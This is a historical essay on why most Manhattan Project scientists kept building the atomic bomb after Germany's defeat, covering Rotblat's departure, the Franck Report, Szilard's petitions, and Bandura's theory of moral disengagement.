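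By his own account, the physicist Richard Feynman kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat because it did not occur to him to reconsider. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a BBC interview, Feynman (1981) said that he had joined the project because of the German danger and then worked very hard to make it succeed. He thought it had been immoral of him to forget "the reason that I said I was doing it".

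Paul Olum, a young theorist at Los Alamos, gave a similar account in *Hiroshima*, a memoir he wrote in 1983. He still believed that the German threat had left them no choice at the beginning. But he was quite certain by the time Germany surrendered that Japan had no bomb, and he knew of no scientist there who had faced a decision about whether to leave. He thought the best explanation, though not one to be proud of, was that "it just is hard to stop" when the work is nearly finished.

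Those who stayed had two reasonable excuses, and one was that the war was not over. American commanders were planning to invade Japan with about 1.5 million men, starting in November. The physicist Leona Marshall Libby, who worked at Hanford, had a brother fighting on Okinawa and a brother-in-law whose minesweeper would be among the first ships into a Japanese harbor. She said she had no regrets. Someone in her position could sincerely have joined to stop Hitler and stayed to end the war with Japan.

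The other excuse was that the scientists knew too little about the war. Few of the staff saw the intelligence on Germany, and the rest had good reason to go on fearing a German bomb through the winter. That excuse no longer applied once Germany surrendered. Olum adds that the scientists did not fully know the military situation in the Pacific, which gave them reason to be cautious about judging whether Japan was close to collapse. But they could tell without secret intelligence that their original reason for building the bomb had gone.

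Makhijani thinks that by late 1944 the project had too much momentum for anything in Germany to stop it. The papers of Groves and Byrnes support this for the officials, who had a real military purpose but also feared having to explain the project's huge cost. The evidence about the scientists is mostly their own recollections. Feynman and Olum were speaking after more than thirty years of the nuclear arms race, which may have made them judge their younger selves more harshly, just as Groves had reasons to defend himself. Still, neither Feynman nor Olum had anything obvious to gain by admitting that he had not thought about whether to continue. They cannot speak for colleagues who did think about it and decided that ending the war was reason enough.

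Olum also remembered the argument that by April 1945 the bomb was essentially done, so they might as well finish it. That argument gets stronger the longer people wait to ask whether they should stop.

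## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave, and why was he almost alone?

Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. By his own account, he joined only because Hitler might get a bomb, and he asked to leave within days of hearing that Germany was not building one. Most of the evidence comes from an article he published forty years later and interviews he gave after that, and historians have questioned parts of the story.

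### A reason that could expire

When Rotblat saw in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, he feared somebody would build it. The Independent quotes his recollection that "the thought that I would do it did not occur". That April he moved from Warsaw to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron.

In August he went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola, and showed his calculations to Ludwik Wertenstein, the physicist who had taught him. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with them. According to Rotblat's account, reproduced in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, Wertenstein said he would never do such work himself but would not advise Rotblat, who had to follow his own conscience. Tola was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel, so Rotblat returned to Liverpool alone, two days before the war began. Germany overran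 Poland within weeks, and Rotblat asked Chadwick to let him start work on a bomb.

Rotblat had spent months looking for a justification before he settled on deterrence, and he later rejected even that. According to *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he came to think Hitler would have used a bomb whatever the consequences, so a threat to retaliate would not have worked. But because his case for deterrence plainly depended on Germany, he could tell when it no longer applied.

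### Los Alamos in 1944

In March 1944, soon after Rotblat reached Los Alamos, General Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was staying. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, and Rotblat was too stunned to reply. He had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

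Rotblat's versions of the remark differ. In 1985 he wrote that Groves had called this the "real purpose", and added that the meaning was clear whatever the exact words. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded by the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, he said Groves had called it one purpose of the project. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) quotes a third version, "the whole purpose". The difference matters because a general could build a bomb to beat Germany and also expect it to be useful against the Soviets later. Groves later said that he had seen Russia as an enemy almost from the start, which makes some remark of this kind believable. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, also finds it plausible, though he thinks there is something "too perfect" about the story.

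Niels Bohr added to Rotblat's worries by talking to him about the nuclear arms race that Bohr foresaw between East and West. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes he stayed to talk. Rotblat told Spencer, in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, that these talks took place in May and June 1944. Until then he had thought about Germany and hardly at all about the world after the war.

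Rotblat was also losing his fear of a German bomb, and he was better informed than most of his colleagues because Chadwick passed intelligence on to him. Chadwick once told him that the Germans were putting up strange structures on the Normandy and Belgian coasts, and asked whether they could be planning to shell London with radioactive material. Rotblat calculated that they could not make enough to do any damage. He remembered Chadwick telling him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. A few days later Rotblat said he wanted to leave.

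### Why the others stayed

Rotblat found that the most common reason for staying was curiosity. Many scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work against its further use once peace came. In his National Security Archive interview, he added that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many people's minds about using the bomb. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these scientists had a social conscience, but that they were a minority and most of their colleagues were content to let others decide.

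Nobody on this list stayed because of a rival. Saving American lives was a serious reason that someone could hold sincerely. Waiting for the test was a worse plan, since it left only three weeks for debate before the United States bombed Hiroshima. The list is Rotblat's impression of colleagues he disagreed with. He based it on conversations before he announced that he was leaving and long afterwards, because security forbade him to discuss the subject in between. Still, Feynman's admission that he never reconsidered is consistent with it.

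Rotblat told Sherwin that in any large group somebody is bound to be at one end of the range. He also felt a special responsibility because he had proposed the Liverpool work, while most of his colleagues had joined projects that others had started.

Rotblat also had practical advantages. He answered to Chadwick, a friend, rather than to Oppenheimer, and he had work waiting for him in Liverpool. Brown quotes Chadwick as seeing "very obvious advantages" in Rotblat's return, since nobody in England had wider experience of the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Cambridge University Library's *University of Liverpool papers, 1936* lists him as Director of Research in Nuclear Physics at Liverpool from 1945. The colleagues who feared for their careers may have had more to lose.

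### What leaving cost him

Chadwick was unhappy about Rotblat's request to leave and warned of trouble with the Americans. Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, had to approve the release. He showed Chadwick a dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a spy. According to the dossier, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb.

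The contact was Elspeth Bobbs, a young Englishwoman who had lived in Liverpool and had been losing her hearing since childhood. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Elspeth Bobbs’s Interview*, she recalled that Rotblat visited on most Saturdays. They walked her dog and talked about Europe, literature and music, but never about his work. He wired her house so that lights came on in the kitchen when somebody knocked at the door. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they broke a security regulation. However, the agents' dossier included dates and places that Rotblat could disprove, and de Silva conceded that it was worthless.

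De Silva nevertheless insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so he and Chadwick settled on the story about his wife. Rotblat's colleagues gave him a farewell party, and Lamperti adds that he had to promise to have no further contact with them. The secrecy worked so well that Robert Wilson, who ran the cyclotron group Rotblat had worked in, wrote many years later that he would have expected at least one scientist to leave after Germany's defeat, not knowing that Rotblat had already left.

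Rotblat also lost his research notes and letters. He had packed them in a box, which Chadwick helped him put on the train from Washington to New York. The box was missing when he arrived, and he never recovered it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* mentions a suspicion that de Silva took it to keep the papers from the Soviets. The spying accusation outlasted the war. According to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Joseph Rotblat*, the United States did not let him back in until 1964, though Bobbs remembered the ban as lasting only four or five years.

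### Was he pushed out?

Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, argues that Rotblat was partly pushed out. In 1943 Britain offered him citizenship so that he could join the American project, but he refused because he meant to go home to Poland after the war. Groves made an exception for him, but did not want foreign scientists taking what they knew to other countries. French scientists working on the project in Canada wanted to return to Paris and see Frédéric Joliot, by then a known Communist, and this caused a row between the American and British governments. Wellerstein, reporting a talk by Brown, explains that it therefore suited Chadwick to rid his team of everyone who was not British.

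Wellerstein dates the French dispute to December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, he asked before the dispute began, so the dispute can explain only why Chadwick and the Americans were willing to let him go. But the October date comes from Rotblat himself. Sherwin challenged it because the American mission had not yet found direct evidence about the German program. Rotblat replied that intelligence had learned something earlier. If he was wrong by a month or two, he asked to leave at about the same time as the dispute, and Brown's explanation becomes stronger.

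Robert Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, raised a different problem in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Groves's appointment book shows that he saw Rotblat in Washington on 25 February 1944, although Rotblat remembered reaching Los Alamos in January. Groves was at Los Alamos from 1 to 3 March and from 25 to 29 March, and Norris thinks the dinner took place during the second visit. Rotblat then stayed for another eight months. Norris concluded that the news about Germany was a more likely cause of Rotblat's departure than the remark about the Soviets.

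Rotblat said much the same. The remark made him unhappy, but Chadwick's news made him decide to leave. He stayed after learning that his superiors had other plans for the bomb, and left once he was sure that Germany did not have one. This is how someone would behave if the German threat was his reason for working on the bomb.

Rotblat had personal reasons too. He began his 1985 article by warning that he had left out personal elements and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". He had received Tola's last letter from Warsaw in the first winter of the war. He took all his belongings to America because he planned to return to Poland directly from there. He had long been worried about her, but by October 1944 the Soviets held part of the country and he had more hope of finding her. The cover story was therefore partly true. In 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered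 her.

By the time Rotblat told the story in public, he was a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, so a simple moral tale suited him. But he told Sherwin that he had not wanted to discuss it, and that he wrote the article only because an editor, John Holdren, required it in return for a favor. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that papers in his archive contradict some of his account. Bobbs supports the main point of that account. She remembered that he disliked the work and told her he would leave as soon as he could, and she thought this was because he had found out that Germany had no bomb. But she was speaking in 2017, when his version was well known.

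Rotblat probably did want to leave once Germany was out of the race, and other people had their own reasons for letting him go. Brown calls the true circumstances "no less noble" than the simple version. Brown also points out that after leaving, Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics for several years to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic program. He decided only after Hiroshima to move into medical physics and campaign against nuclear weapons.

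### Those who never joined

Some physicists refused from the start to take any part in building the wartime bomb. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner. Meitner had helped to explain fission. Wertenstein had decided before the war that he would not do such work.

Isidor Rabi's refusal was less complete. Oppenheimer offered to make him associate director at Los Alamos, but Rabi was developing radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He feared Hitler as much as anyone at Los Alamos did, but he thought radar would help more against him than a bomb that might not be ready in time. Lamperti quotes him as saying of the war that "we could lose it with insufficient radar". His wife also did not want to move, and he had hated bombing since seeing pictures of a Japanese attack on a suburb of Shanghai. But he admitted that he minded bombing less when the targets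 were German. He also did some consulting at Los Alamos and accepted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a way to end the war quickly.

These refusals help explain why Rotblat was almost alone. The people with the firmest objections never went to Los Alamos, so those who did go had already found some way to accept the work. There may also have been others like him. Security kept his reason secret even from the head of his own group, and could have done the same with someone else's.

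### What he did not say

Rotblat ended his article by asking whether people had learned enough to avoid repeating their mistakes, and answered, "I am not sure even about myself." He was not an absolute pacifist, and he could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose. He thought that people abandon their morals once a war starts, so the important thing was to prevent the war.

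He also obeyed de Silva's order and left without disclosing anything, so his departure gave no colleague a reason to reconsider. He told Spencer in 1994 that many scientists like him would not have worked on the project if they had known what it was for. Yet he had heard Groves's remark at a private dinner, so while at Los Alamos he repeated it to at most one colleague, the physicist Martin Deutsch.

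## What did the Franck Report and the Szilard petition ask for?

In June and July 1945, scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago twice tried to change how the United States would use the atomic bomb, but they did not ask anyone to stop building bombs. The Franck Report, written by a committee under the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Leo Szilard collected signatures for a petition to President Truman.

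Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) explains that the Met Lab's scientists had the time and distance to have second thoughts because the lab had finished its main work. On 1 June, Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on its findings the next day, and *The Franck Report and Its Critics* traces the burst of activity in Chicago to that briefing.

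### The Franck Report

Franck's committee had seven members, including Szilard, Glenn Seaborg and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the text. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, predicted that without international control a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after America revealed the bomb. Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. Secrecy would not hold them back for long, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Controlling the known uranium mines would not work either, since a country as big as the Soviet Union probably had large deposits of its own. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.)

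The committee doubted that more and better bombs would keep America safe. A rival that expected to be outgunned might be tempted to strike first, especially if it suspected the United States of hostile intentions. Jervis later analyzed this problem as the security dilemma. American industry and population were packed into a few large cities, and the only other protection the committee could think of was to disperse them across the country.

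The committee therefore urged restraint mainly because of future rivals. It accepted that a surprise attack on Japan might save American lives, but argued that the attack would shock the Soviet Union and even friendly countries, which would then find it hard to trust an American proposal to abolish the weapon. It suggested first exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could still use the bomb on Japan later if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a particular area.

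That advice assumed that countries could agree on international control. If agreement looked hopeless, the committee, whose members were the best-known dissenters in the Manhattan Project, thought even a demonstration might be a mistake and favored building more bombs in secret. It reasoned that rivals would be more reluctant to join the race if they had to guess whether the weapon worked, and that the United States could use the delay to extend its lead. The committee expected a new production method to supply a substantial stockpile of bombs in five or six years. It also saw a risk in waiting, because other countries might find out about the secret work and become more distrustful.

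The committee expected people to ask why scientists who had started the project were now reluctant to use its product. It answered that the "compelling reason" for working so fast had been the fear that Germany could make a bomb and would have no scruples about using it. An Army censor later blotted out the next sentence. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered it from an original copy. In it, the committee worried that an early, unannounced attack might cause other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is not completely sure of the word "nascent".

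The committee also answered the argument about money that worried Byrnes and Groves. It pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but had not used them, and that polls showed Americans would disapprove of using gas even to speed up victory over Japan. The committee thought the public would understand that a country can prepare a weapon and reserve it for an extreme emergency.

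The committee proposed international control through either rationing uranium ore or allowing unlimited production while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium. Rationing was simpler but would also prevent nuclear power. Accounting would allow nuclear power, but a country could stockpile material and then break the agreement, so the committee mentioned diluting the material so that it would need years of further processing before it could be used in weapons. It insisted on working controls because "no paper agreement can be sufficient".

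### The Scientific Panel's reply

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he gave it to an assistant. Compton attached a memo criticizing the committee for ignoring "the probable net saving of many lives". He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. His first criticism was unfair, because the committee had discussed the lives a surprise attack might save and argued that the loss of trust could matter more.

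Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Compton also left out the conditions under which the committee would have accepted an attack. On 26 June, Stimson's assistant George Harrison described the report to him as opposing the use of the bomb against any enemy at that time. Stimson may never have read the report himself.

The Interim Committee had a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June they gave their advice on the first use of the bomb. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* that their fellow scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others wanted to save American lives by using it immediately, and thought this would also improve the chances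 of preventing future wars. The Panel sided with the second group. Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

The Panel did recommend that the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and ask them for suggestions on how to cooperate. Its members also wrote that scientists had no special competence in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised, although they had just given advice on one. Officials later cited the Panel as proof that scientists had been able to express their views.

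The Interim Committee accepted the Panel's position on 21 June, but it had made up its mind earlier. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, lists a memorandum of 6 June that already recorded the plan to attack "without prior warning". Franck's committee finished its report five days later. Rabinowitch recalled feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", because scientists could write to Washington or go and talk to somebody there but never got any reaction.

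### Szilard's two petitions

In his cover letter to the petition, dated July 4, 1945, Szilard wrote that it was important for many scientists to go on record as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds, however small the chance of influencing events (Szilard, 1945). He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protesting would have risked the Germans' lives and liberty, while the scientists in Chicago risked only the "displeasure" of some of the people in charge.

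Szilard had written the first version of his petition the day before. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He compared American air raids on Japan to the German raids on England that Americans had condemned, and asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

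Szilard then rewrote the petition to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. Its 70 signers included Szilard, the physicist Eugene Wigner, biologists, junior chemists and a technician. They explained that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States during the war, against which the only defense might be to strike back with the same weapon. "Today, with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted," they wrote. Rotblat had joined the project for a similar reason and left when he concluded that it no longer applied. The signers asked the president to restrict his use of the bomb.

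In the final version, Szilard cut his description of the bombs as primarily a means of annihilating cities and his comparison with the German raids. The signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. If Japan did refuse, they wanted him to consider the moral responsibilities before deciding. They also warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons without any control, every city would be in danger of sudden annihilation. They wrote that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint".

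Compton later said that Szilard had first demanded an outright ban and that his colleagues had made him accept military use. Kirstein replies that the petition's first and final versions were strikingly similar and that neither rejected the bomb unconditionally. The first version allowed the government to reconsider if Japan refused published terms, but left this exception out of its closing request. The final version included it in the request, so Szilard had softened the petition, but by less than Compton claimed.

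Kirstein goes further and argues that Szilard's position did not differ much from government policy. The government arguably met the petition's first condition. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan had not accepted them when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. The declaration threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic bomb, but Szilard had not asked for a specific warning. The Franck Report is harder to reconcile with official policy because it called for showing the bomb to the world before anyone decided to use it on Japan.

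### Other petitions at Oak Ridge

Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists at Clinton Laboratories were already discussing the bomb. Eighteen of them essentially agreed with Szilard but replaced his final paragraph. They wanted Japan to be given a chance to surrender on terms that allowed peaceful development, and a convincing warning that a new weapon would be used if it refused. They also wanted the allies to share responsibility for using the bomb.

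Another 67 people at Oak Ridge signed a statement asking the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it "without restriction". Gest, who signed the statement as a young researcher, prints it in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Together, the final Chicago petition and the two from Oak Ridge had about 155 signatures. Compartmentalization limited how many people could have signed.

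Two other men at Oak Ridge, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition in favor of using the bomb. They said they spoke for Americans with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific, and accused Szilard of endangering the project's security. Parker also wrote to Compton that victory with such an impressive weapon would help American diplomats tame the "hard-booted Russian ego". Franck's committee, by contrast, had seen a future Soviet rival as a reason for restraint.

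### How did the Chicago scientists vote?

At Compton's request, Farrington Daniels, who directed the Met Lab under him, polled the scientists in July. About 250 people received the questions and 150 replied by putting the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
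| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep all development as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

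People have drawn different conclusions from these figures. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a deputy of Groves, added options 1 and 2 and wrote that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Gest prefers to add options 2 and 3, which gives 72 percent in favor of some demonstration followed by a new chance to surrender. Gizmodo quotes a writer who added options 1, 2 and 3 and found that 87 percent favored some sort of military use. Someone could also add options 2, 3 and 4, which total 83 percent, and claim that more than 80 percent wanted only a demonstration.

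The last claim depends on what voters thought a "military demonstration in Japan" meant. Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing military and civilian targets alike. Option 2 distinguished the demonstration from "full use", so its supporters may have imagined something much smaller than Hiroshima, but the demonstration would still have been an attack on Japan. Only 37 percent chose a harmless demonstration, in options 3 and 4, and most of them accepted full use later if Japan refused to surrender. The 13 percent who chose options 4 and 5 wanted no military use.

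The poll did not include the petition's main demand, which was to publish detailed surrender terms first. It also had no option to stop work. Even under option 5, which got three votes, the United States would continue to develop atomic weapons in secret.

### How officials stopped the petition

Szilard also wanted signatures from Los Alamos. He had realized that a test must be near when the authorities suddenly banned phone calls to the lab from Chicago and Oak Ridge. The physicist Edward Teller was supposed to circulate the petition there, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes Teller as saying he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of "the right intention". But Gest mentions evidence that Teller had agreed with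 Oppenheimer all along. At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating further because it implied that the project had a usable bomb.

Colleagues pressed Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. On 19 July he gave Compton the signed copy in a separate envelope and asked that only someone authorized to open the president's mail see the names. Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July. Nichols recommended forwarding them to the president, partly because this would help "confine their activities to proper channels". He also assured Groves that the papers, taken together, generally supported the existing plans for the bomb.

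Groves kept the papers for about a week and sent them to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima. Officials there decided not to forward them to the White House. R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, later recorded that they did so because the proper authorities had already settled the question, scientists had been able to express their opinions through the Scientific Panel, and Truman was abroad. Truman never saw the petition. Arneson also described the petition as urging that the bomb not be used in the war, and left out its conditions.

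Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, but Groves had it reclassified as secret, although it contained no technical information. Szilard asked why, and an officer replied in a letter stamped "Secret". The officer assumed that Groves did not want readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project that might have slowed its work. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

### Did the Army punish the signers?

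Two undated lists in the petition's file at the National Archives classify the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", and many entries include the date the person left the project. Gene Dannen, who published details of the lists alongside Szilard's text, dates one to late 1945 and the other to late 1946. He thinks the Army made them to retaliate against the signers. Kirstein describes intelligence officers monitoring the scientists, but finds "no evidence of a post-petition purge".

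The lists prove that somebody kept track of the signers for more than a year, but they do not show what happened to the signers as a result. A departure date proves little on its own, because many people left the project when the war ended. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers continued in weapons work, and that many could not get security clearance while others refused such work on moral grounds. Showing that signing harmed their careers would require comparing them with similar colleagues who did not sign. The evidence that Groves wanted to punish Szilard is better. Groves looked for proof of wrongdoing and asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British, but found nothing he could use.

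### Why did the signers keep the secret?

None of these scientists took their case to the press or the public before Hiroshima. Secrecy rules are one obvious reason. The first page of the Franck Report carried a warning that the Espionage Act prohibited showing it to any unauthorized person. Szilard's remark that they risked only displeasure was about signing an internal petition, whereas a newspaper interview could have sent him to prison. Scientists at different sites could not easily talk to each other, and the Interim Committee had discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists" at its meeting on 31 May. The official channels also kept people who were inclined to object busy until it was too late.

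But the scientists may also have thought it was wrong to reveal the bomb. The petition's signers agreed that the United States had to win the war quickly. Franck's committee expected the arms race to start as soon as the world learned about the bomb, so a leak to a newspaper would have started it without the international audience or the American promise of restraint that the committee wanted. If its pessimistic assumptions held, the committee wanted the bomb kept secret for years. Szilard had been arguing for secrecy since 1939. In August 1945, while fighting to publish his petition, he told the University of Chicago's chancellor that he had opposed even the authorized release of technical information. He thought scientists might need to hold back in public while the government tried to negotiate international control, but that they should do so voluntarily and resist coercion.

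The scientists' silence before Hiroshima could have come from fear of prison or from a belief that disclosure was wrong, and their behavior after the war suggests that both played a part. Members of the Chicago group had evidently wanted a public debate, because they began to campaign openly once the government had revealed the bomb. They helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September, and in October Rabinowitch and John Simpson, who had signed the petition, published an article in *Life* arguing that scientists had a duty to warn the public about nuclear weapons. But in January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army for permission to publish the Franck Report, and the *Bulletin* printed it that May with the censor's changes.

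## How do weapons scientists quiet moral doubt?

Rotblat said the idea of deterrence let him quiet his conscience about building a bomb. The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do this and called it moral disengagement. The "if we don't, they will" argument fits his theory closely. But the theory is hard to apply to weapons scientists without first deciding that their work was wrong, which many of them would dispute.

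### Bandura's theory

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) starts from the idea that people learn standards of right and wrong and condemn themselves when they fall short. They usually avoid doing what they think is wrong because they expect to feel this way. But they can also keep a standard and stop applying it in a particular case, so someone who would never hurt a neighbor can help build a bomb without feeling guilty.

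People can quiet moral doubt by changing how they see the act, their own part in it, its effects or its victims. Bandura lists eight mechanisms for doing this. The table below includes Bandura's example of the arms dealer Frank Terpil and the example of a missile factory from Reichert's research review, *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Example from weapons work |
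|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | A designer says that nuclear warheads save lives by preventing war |
| Euphemistic language | Gives the harm a milder name | Planners call the civilians a bomb would kill "collateral damage" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something as bad or worse | Terpil doubted that the makers of napalm felt any more responsible than he did |
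| Displacement of responsibility | Holds an authority responsible | A physicist builds a bomb and leaves the president to answer for its use |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads responsibility over many people | A foreman in a missile factory thinks about efficient production, not about what missiles do |
| Disregard of consequences | Avoids, plays down or disbelieves the harm | Terpil said of his customers' plans, "I don't ever want to know that" |
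| Dehumanization | Treats the victims as less than human | Truman, defending the atomic bombings in a letter of 11 August 1945, compared Japan to "a beast" |
| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims or the circumstances | Rotblat recalled colleagues who accepted using the bomb after hearing of Japanese cruelty to prisoners |

Bandura thinks the first three mechanisms are the most powerful when people combine them, because people who come to see harmful work as noble can take pride in doing it well instead of feeling guilty. The change is usually gradual. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped condemned men's legs to the gas chamber chair for 126 executions. At first he thought about it when he got home, but eventually "it was just another job".

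Some of the evidence comes from a laboratory experiment that Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975. Participants supervised people solving problems, and could punish poor performance with electric shocks of different strengths. (Nobody actually received a shock.) Some supervisors chose the punishment on their own and others chose it as a group, and the researchers described the problem-solvers to them in human, neutral or animal terms. Supervisors chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility and when they had heard the problem-solvers described as animals.

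Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Bandura also uses, show that people are more willing to obey orders to hurt someone when the victim is farther away. Milgram ordered participants to give another person what they believed were dangerous shocks. About 65 percent obeyed to the end when the victim was in another room, but only 30 percent did when they had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. Weapons designers are much farther from their victims than anyone in Milgram's laboratory, since they work years before anyone uses the weapon, if anyone ever does.

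### How the rival argument fits the theory

A scientist who says "if we don't, they will" can be using several of these mechanisms at once. The argument is a moral justification because it gives the work a worthy purpose, defending the country against Hitler. It also involves a comparison with something worse, the enemy's bomb. Bandura describes people who point to a threat they expect from an adversary and conclude that their own violence will prevent more suffering than it causes.

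The argument also lets scientists blame the rival for their own weapons work. Bandura observes that when two sides keep reacting to each other, either side can pick out a defensive move by the other and call it the provocation. In a security dilemma, people can do this without lying because the rival did arm. Scientists who add that somebody else would do the job anyway also make their own responsibility seem smaller.

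Bandura calls calculations that weigh one harm against another "quite slippery", though he does not think they are always dishonest. They depend on guesses about the future, and people who already prefer a violent option tend to see the threat as more serious. The people who gather the information may also have a policy to defend. Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced this problem because Groves ran both the bomb project and much of the intelligence work on Germany.

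Historical comparisons can also mislead people. Bandura cites an experiment by Thomas Gilovich, who asked participants how the United States should respond when a totalitarian country threatened a small one. Participants were more in favor of intervening if the description resembled the Munich crisis of 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler, than if it resembled Vietnam. Scientists who think of each new rival as another Hitler may overestimate the danger in the same way.

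Secrecy makes some of the mechanisms easier to use. Bandura writes that when an organization divides its work into small routine jobs, people stop thinking about whether the work is right and concentrate on doing their own part efficiently. Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project had much the same effect. But workers who did not know what they were making had no guilt to avoid, so the theory applies only to the minority who knew.

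### The survey evidence

Researchers have mostly tested the theory on schoolchildren and the general public. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of course notes on moral psychology, describes a questionnaire that Bandura and three colleagues published in 1996 for children aged 10 to 15. It had four statements for each mechanism, such as "Slapping and shoving someone is just a way of joking." Children who agreed with more statements were more aggressive and felt less guilt. But a single factor could account for their answers to all 32 statements, so the questionnaire seems to measure a general readiness to excuse harm and cannot show which of the eight mechanisms a child uses.

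For the best-known study of attitudes to war, Alfred McAlister, Bandura and S. V. Owen were surveying randomly chosen American adults by telephone when terrorists attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. They had finished about two-thirds of the interviews. They stopped and resumed two weeks later so they could compare answers from before and after the attacks.

The researchers measured moral disengagement with 11 questions. After the attacks, many more people agreed that in some countries the leaders and their followers "are no better than animals". Support for bombing Iraq also rose. In their statistical model, the attacks increased support for military force entirely by increasing moral disengagement.

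This finding is weaker than it sounds because the researchers' measure of disengagement included agreeing that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, object that people may sincerely believe this. They point out that hardly anyone would risk losing self-respect by saying that the Allied landings in France in 1944 were right. The attacks also gave people new information about the danger they faced, so anyone who became more willing to use force afterward may have been responding to evidence, not suppressing guilt.

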